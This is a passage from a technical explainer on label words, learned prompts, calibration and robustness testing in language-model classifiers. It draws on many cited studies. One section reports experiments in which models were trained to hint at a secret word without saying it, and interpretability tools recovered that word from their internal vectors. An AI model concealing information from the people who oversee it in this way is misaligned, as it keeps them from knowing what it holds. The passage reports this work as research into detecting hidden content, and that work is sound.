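Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether the same problem undermines prompting as a lower bound. Their search method, which learns vectors instead of words, predicted a further 6.4 per cent of the facts in a standard test. They also searched for prompts on randomly initialised models, which cannot have learned any facts from text, and still got some correct answers. The training facts differed from the test facts, so the prompts must have picked up general regularities,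 such as which answers are common.

Across the 15 models that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested, hand-written prompts averaged 22.0 per cent and automatic prompts 32.6 per cent. Always giving the most common answer scored 26.9 per cent. Some of the automatic prompts' advantage could come from making common answers more likely, rather than from drawing out more of what the models had learned.

This shortcut is less of a problem in classification with equal numbers of each class, because always giving the same answer scores no better than chance. But other shortcuts remain. If contradicting pairs often contain "no" or "nobody", a search could find label words whose scores respond only to "no" and "nobody", perhaps even in a model with random weights.

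### Nearest words that describe another task

Some methods learn vectors and then look up the closest words to interpret them. As Rakotonirina and colleagues note, Khashabi and colleagues showed in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) that this can be badly misleading. They found learned prompts that performed well even though their nearest words were ones the researchers had chosen in advance, which could describe an entirely different task.

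An invented example with three numbers per vector shows how this can happen. Let "translate" be (1, 0, 0) and "summarise" be (0, 1, 0), and suppose a prompt sorts film reviews correctly whenever its last number is 5.

| Learned prompt | Distance to "translate" | Distance to "summarise" | Sorts film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 5) | 5.0 | 5.2 | yes |
| (0, 1, 5) | 5.2 | 5.0 | yes |

The number that produces the result does not affect which word is closer. With a thousand numbers per vector, this can happen in many more ways.

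The same problem affects "gomery", the nearest word to one of the class vectors that Hambardzumyan and colleagues learned for MNLI. It matters less for "Hi" and "##found", because those classifiers compute their answers from the words' own embeddings, so replacing the words would change the calculation. But only the differences between the embeddings affect the answers, so much of a word's meaning may have no effect.

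### Asking for a description

RoBERTa can't write sentences explaining why it chose "Hi", but a second model might describe RoBERTa's mask vector in words. Researchers have built several tools that do this for generative models. Patchscopes inserts one internal vector into a model and prompts the model with a question about it. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, trains a model to answer questions about a whole layer's vectors.

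*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools with a model that saw only the original text, using questions about facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of fact.

| What the describing model received | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Ministral, 8 billion |
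|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 64% | 68% |
| A whole layer's vectors (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| One vector (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |

The internal vectors gave no advantage over the text, so good scores on questions like these can't show that a description reveals anything about the model under study.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained one model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes, then used a second model to read those tastes from the first model's vectors. Both tools scored zero on all six kinds of question. In another version, the people had familiar kinds of names but shuffled attributes. The second model's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the first model had learned, so they mostly reflected the second model's own associations.

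#### Secret words

Other experiments show that descriptions can go beyond the text. In a natural language autoencoder, one part turns an internal vector into a short paragraph, and another turns the paragraph back into a vector. Training rewards them for getting close to the original vector. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing autoencoders to 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each of four base models had three versions, one each for "moon", "ship" and "snow".

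The three versions received identical prompts, which contained none of these words. At positions in this shared text, a version's own secret word appeared in 12 to 25 per cent of the descriptions, and another version's word in at most 2.8 per cent. The difference must therefore have come from the models' internal vectors.

This is compatible with the zero scores on invented biographies. "Moon" is an ordinary word that the describing model had already learned, and the model keeping the secret was apparently representing it at the time. The describing model had never learned the invented tastes. A description might name RoBERTa's distinction between the classes if it matches an ordinary concept, but a fluent description could easily miss it if it is a mixture of clues for which English has no word.

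#### Descriptions that work without being true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild a vector without being true. Suppose the autoencoder described every entailing pair as "a cheerful text" and every other pair as "a gloomy text". Its second part could learn this code and rebuild the vectors well, although the descriptions would be false. Training penalizes descriptions that stray from normal English, which discourages gibberish but not false statements.

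Odd label words raise the same difficulty, because "Hi" can identify a class without describing it.

Editing a description and observing the effect is a stronger test. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, the descriptions at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model then ended its next line with "mouse", which shows that the vector influences the rhyme. In another experiment, researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's answers changed too. Šekrst and Geld point out that this result leaves open whether the vector represents a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

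A description can also be right for some texts and wrong for others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) studied features, which are recurring patterns that researchers extract from a model's vectors and another model labels. Features whose labels described a meaning failed to respond up to four times as often when that meaning was expressed in Serbian as when it was reworded in English. Karne selected features that responded to the English originals, which favours English, so the factor of four is an upper estimate. The selection favoured neither Serbian script, but the features still failed to respond up to 1.35 times as often to sentences in Cyrillic script as to the same sentences in Latin script. A label word found on photo captions could likewise be wrong for other kinds of text.

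#### Self-explanations

Generative models can also answer questions about their own behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma 12 questions about each new word, such as what responses of that kind are like, although they had never given Gemma a description of what the words were for. A Gemini model condensed the answers into instructions, which the researchers gave to Gemma in place of the new word. On average, these instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 92 per cent for the trained word and 39 per cent for the best one-word synonym.

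The instructions could work even if Gemma reported nothing about itself. The questions included the trained word, so the answers could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that made Gemma overuse "like", where Gemini may have detected how often the answers used "like". Similarly, a model trained to be brief would give brief answers to questions about brevity.

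Li and colleagues say that research on whether models can report on their own internal states is mixed, and they cite earlier findings that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. A fair test of whether a model can explain an odd label word would need a hidden rule that nobody could guess from the task. Researchers could train a generative model to answer "Hi" only for entailing pairs that mention an animal, then ask it what "Hi" stands for. If it mentioned animals, it would be reporting something about its training, whereas "entailment" would be a plausible guess. A second model, given only the question, would show how close a guess can come to the rule.

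### What a found word supports

The evidence supports the claim that BERT gives "##found" and its partner words more probability, relative to the other classes' label words, when the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. This claim covers only sentence pairs like those in the test, with the chosen trigger tokens. Most of the evidence about "Hi" comes from the model after fine-tuning, so it describes the retrained classifier more than the original RoBERTa.

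Stronger statements would have to pass further tests:

| Statement | Test |
|---|---|
| The model learned the distinction from its original training text. | The same search does much worse on a model with random weights. |
| The model detects entailment and not a clue that usually accompanies it. | The words still work on pairs chosen so that the clue is no help. |
| The word means entailment to the model in general. | It works in other templates, and a request containing it leads a generative model to write entailing sentences. |
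| Other models share this meaning. | The word works in models that took no part in the search, and does better there than random words from the same shortlist. |

Researchers should run the same tests on "Yes". If "Yes", an ordinary word for the class, also failed them, the tests would be too strict to count as evidence against "Hi".

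## Whether a classifier with odd label words can be relied on

Someone who only wants sentence pairs sorted correctly needs to know whether the accuracy measured on test pairs will hold for their own pairs, not whether "Hi" means entailment in RoBERTa. Doctors relied on aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and a classifier could likewise pass every performance test while its label words remained unexplained.

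Sensible label words can also fail. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered "con" far too often on a news dataset when its options were "pro", "con" and "neutral".

An explanation is still useful because it helps predict failures, such as a loss of accuracy when the blank moves. Without one, the user has to test each such change separately.

### What breaks a learned prompt

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, built two kinds of classifier for natural language inference, both on RoBERTa-large. For one, they used AutoPrompt to find ten trigger tokens and three label words per class. For the other, they wrote a prompt by hand with the label words "yes", "maybe" and "no", and fine-tuned the model. Both learned from 200 labelled pairs, and the researchers repeated the process with four samples. They then altered the prompts or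 the test data without retraining. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Change | AutoPrompt, CB | Hand-written, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Hand-written, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 95.1 | 37.7 | 65.5 |
| Prompt tokens shuffled | 54.2 | 92.7 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| One token deleted, worst position | 59.4 | 93.3 | 36.6 | 55.4 |
| Three tokens deleted at random | 56.0 | 94.6 | 35.8 | 52.6 |
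| Learned from the other dataset | 42.9 | 43.8 | 36.1 | 43.4 |

On MNLI, AutoPrompt is barely better than guessing even before any change, so the later drops there mean little. Shin and colleagues got far better results with the same method and model on SICK-E, so a good result on one dataset doesn't show that the method works for the task in general.

On CB, shuffling the prompt lowers AutoPrompt's score by 14 points and the hand-written version's by two. This comparison favours the hand-written prompt because its only tokens are a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma. Fine-tuning also stores what it learns in the model's weights, which shuffling doesn't change, whereas everything AutoPrompt learns is in its choice of tokens. AutoPrompt may therefore be fragile because of where it stores what it learns rather than because its words are odd. If so, a fine-tuned classifier with "Hi" as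 a label word should behave more like the hand-written version. Ishibashi and colleagues did not test this, since they changed the tokens around the blank, not the label words.

Both methods do worse when the training and test datasets differ. With "yes", "maybe" and "no" as label words, accuracy on CB is 95.1 per cent after training on CB but 43.8 per cent after training on MNLI.

Two annotators also edited the second sentences of 100 pairs. In one pair, the first sentence mentions a family's eldest boy and the second says the family only had daughters, a contradiction. One edit changed the second sentence to say they had no sons, which leaves the answer the same. Another changed it to say they had a boy, which reverses the answer.

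| Test pairs | AutoPrompt, CB | Hand-written, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Hand-written, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5 | 95.5 | 40.5 | 71.0 |
| Edited, same answer | 55.5 | 93.0 | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Edited, opposite answer | 42.3 | 41.8 | 39.4 | 61.2 |

Ishibashi and colleagues concluded that AutoPrompt is more robust than the hand-written prompt because it loses a smaller share of its accuracy, but its accuracy was lower to begin with. When the answer is reversed, the two methods are equally accurate on CB, and the hand-written prompt is still 22 points ahead on MNLI.

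A classifier with sensible label words can fail badly, as the fall from 95.5 to 41.8 per cent shows. It did respond to many of the edits, since repeating its original answers would have scored below 5 per cent. It may have learned clues that usually go with a class, such as a negative word in a contradiction.

### Differences between training runs

A classifier that does well on average can still do badly for someone who trains it only once. In *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul (2023) trained RoBERTa-base five times with each of several sets of label words. The table gives average macro-F1 scores on AG's News, with standard deviations in brackets.

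| Label words | 4 examples per class | 32 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 79.1 (5.1) | 86.7 (4.7) |
| PETAL | 68.1 (7.2) | 85.4 (10.1) |
| AMuLaP | 71.6 (5.9) | 86.2 (7.3) |
| Search guided by the class name | 81.1 (1.2) | 87.7 (2.2) |

With 32 examples per class, the average scores are within about two points of each other, but the spread is much wider for PETAL and AMuLaP. A single run with PETAL's words could easily score ten points below the average. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and scores with the hand-picked words vary too.

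When it searches for label words, the last method adds the class name and "and" before the blank, as in "It was business and ____." With four examples per class, the words that best separated business news from other topics were "money", "profit", "people", "family" and "entertainment". AMuLaP's were "to", "50", "2020", "10" and "40". Thaminkaew and colleagues attribute their method's higher scores to its more relevant words.

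### When a word wins because it is common

A classifier can respond correctly to its texts and still give one answer too often, because some label words start with higher scores. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured this label bias in GPT-3 on DBpedia, whose 14 topics are equally frequent in the test data. The model answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It also tended to choose topics more often when their names were more common in ordinary text (correlation 0.67).

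Examples in the prompt also bias the classifier, because GPT-3 favours labels that appear often or near the end of the prompt. With one prompt, reversing the order of two example reviews lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 per cent.

To correct these biases, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the text and kept the rest of the prompt. An unbiased classifier with two classes would give each a probability of 50 per cent, but in one case GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8. They then divided each label word's probability by its probability for the empty input, and chose the class $y$ with the largest result:

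$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Holtzman and colleagues' correction also divides by a baseline probability. Zhao and colleagues' baseline includes the examples in the prompt, so it corrects for the examples' influence as well.

In this invented case, the model prefers "book" for every text:

| Input | "book" | "artist" | "book" ÷ 0.8 | "artist" ÷ 0.2 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
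| N/A | 80% | 20% | 1 | 1 | tie |
| a text about a novel | 95% | 5% | 1.19 | 0.25 | book |
| a text about a singer | 60% | 40% | 0.75 | 2.00 | artist |

With two classes, the correction only raises the cut-off for answering "book" from a probability of 50 per cent to 80 per cent. If the classifier gave "book" a probability of 85 per cent for another text about a singer, its answer would still be wrong.

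With no examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent on AG's News and from 22.0 to 59.7 per cent on DBpedia. On RTE, the inference task, accuracy stayed at 57.8 per cent. The choice of empty input also mattered. In one test on film reviews, accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 69.1 when the input was "the", and to 79.4 when it was "the man".

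#### Later findings on the correction

The correction has also helped other models. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports that it raised Bloom's average accuracy from 71.7 to 75.9 per cent with four examples. The paper's own method, which groups the model's outputs into clusters and matches each cluster to a class, reached 78.5 per cent.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that the "N/A" correction could do harm on tasks with two sentences. If both sentences are "N/A", a model may treat the match as entailment. The input is then not really empty, and dividing by its score adds a new error. Zhou and colleagues instead measured each label word's average score on real, unlabelled texts and subtracted it. They tested two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model, with one example per class in the prompt, and reported the percentage of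 correct answers.

| Model and task | No correction | "N/A" correction | Average of real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 82.5 |
| PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, film reviews (SST-2) | 93.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| PaLM 2-L, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 87.9 |
| PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 81.1 |

On average, the "N/A" correction hurts the smaller model and helps the larger one, so anyone who applies it should check the result. The correction based on real texts does better overall and needs only about ten of them. In 2026, Guo and Yuan used a similar subtraction to restore most of their failing label pairs in newer models.

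Subtracting each label's average score works best when the classes are about equally common. If 90 of 100 reviews are favourable, even a perfect classifier will give "positive" a high average score, and subtracting that average pushes borderline favourable reviews towards "negative". This may be why the correction lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 73.2 to 70.4 per cent on MRPC, where most sentence pairs are paraphrases.

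Zhou and colleagues also used pairs of emoji as label words on RTE. Without the correction, accuracy varied widely between pairs, and the correction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Some odd label words evidently fail because of their starting scores, and users can correct for those scores without replacing the words.

### Whether the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Some researchers think reports of models' sensitivity to wording are exaggerated. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with 12 differently worded prompts. It scored the answers with older methods, which compare the probabilities of the listed answers or look for an exact match in the text. It also used a newer method, in which a second language model judges whether the written answer means the same as the correct one.

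On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across prompts when the researchers compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. (The paper gives the judge's range as 17 points, but 12 results with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

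Exact rules can be just as stable if they accept equivalent answers. On a set of mathematics problems, where the rules matched equal expressions even when they were written differently, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers, which matter to anyone who acts on single classifications. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 prompts. Across the six sets, the answers to only 73 per cent of questions were always right or always wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52 per cent. For the remaining questions, rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was right, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

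A judge also can't help with a classifier like LM-BFF's, because the classifier produces no written answer to judge. If a new template changes which label word scores highest, the decision changes too.

Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format, but not the meaning of the labels. The best evidence on label names comes from Li and colleagues, who changed only the labels and found a large effect. Unrecognised answers can explain very little of that effect, because the models wrote exactly one of the listed options in over 95 per cent of cases. The choice of label names has a real effect, even though much of the apparent sensitivity to a prompt's phrasing can come from the scoring.

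### Labels that feed into research

Researchers increasingly use generative models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on the economy than another's. Taking the conclusions from human labels as correct, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half.

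Even an accurate classifier can produce a false difference between two groups. Suppose that two parties each devote 20 per cent of their sentences to the economy, and that a classifier correctly identifies 90 per cent of those sentences for each party. It also wrongly picks out 10 per cent of the first party's other sentences but only 2 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the first party's style makes the model more likely to predict the label word. The classifier will then label 26 per cent of the first party's sentences as economic, but only 19.6 per cent of the second's. With 1,000 sentences from each party, that difference is more than three times its standard error, even though the classifier is right 93 per cent of the time.

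Baumann and colleagues found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation they could explain, compared with 21 per cent for the task. Yet a dishonest researcher who chose among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could find a significant effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed. Both findings can be true if no prompt is consistently better than the others but each shifts individual results differently. A researcher could then usually get the result they want by trying many versions and reporting only one.

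Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every version they tried. They also found that using only 100 human labels kept the false positive rate to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. These figures combine the effects of models and prompts, so they don't show how much label names contribute.

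#### Following the name or the definition

Political scientists define their categories in codebooks, and these definitions can differ from everyday usage. In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), Halterman and Keith warn that a model may classify texts using what it learned about a concept in pretraining instead of the codebook's definition. They propose checking models in five stages, starting with the codebook itself and with tests that need no labelled texts.

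A codebook might define "protest" to exclude strikes. A model that still labels a strike "protest" is probably using the word's everyday meaning instead of the definition. An arbitrary code such as "K7" may avoid this error because it has no everyday meaning. But the model then has to rely on the definition, and small models can perform poorly with unrelated labels, as the smallest Flan-PaLM did. Researchers could compare "protest" with "K7" on texts where the everyday meaning and the definition would lead to different labels.

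#### Grading answers

When a model grades answers, its verdict is also a label. Hua and colleagues had both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini grade the ARC-Challenge answers, and the two judges' average scores for each of the seven models differed by no more than one point. This comparison changed the judge, so it doesn't show whether the verdict would change if the judge had to answer "A" or "B" instead of "correct" or "incorrect". The judges were also given the right answers, which makes grading easier than assessing an essay.

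### A test procedure

These tests apply to any classifier with label words, including "great" and "terrible":

1. Measure accuracy on a few hundred labelled texts that played no part in the search or the training. Words that fitted the earlier examples by luck will do worse here. With 400 texts and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is 1.5 points. Counting how often the classifier gives each answer will also reveal label bias.
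2. Repeat the search and the training on at least five samples, and look at the worst result as well as the average. A wide spread means that one good result may have been a lucky run.
3. Train again with the label words swapped between classes, and again with random words from the same shortlist. If these controls do equally well, the chosen words deserve no credit for the accuracy.
4. Change the template without retraining. A large drop means that the classifier depends on details such as punctuation or the position of the blank.
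5. Repeat the procedure with a second model. This detects words that work only because of a quirk in the first one, which becomes a practical problem when a provider withdraws or updates a model.
6. Test on texts from another source, and on texts edited so that the correct answer changes. A classifier that relies on clues in its training data will fail here even if it passed on fresh texts from the original source.

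Swapping the label words between classes is informative only if the model is retrained. In a frozen model with two classes, the swap reverses every answer, so random label words are the only useful control.

If random words do as well as "Hi", the classifier is still fit to use, but its success shouldn't be attributed to the meaning of "Hi". If accuracy falls sharply on texts from another source, the classifier can be relied on only for texts like those it learned from, even if its label words are sensible.
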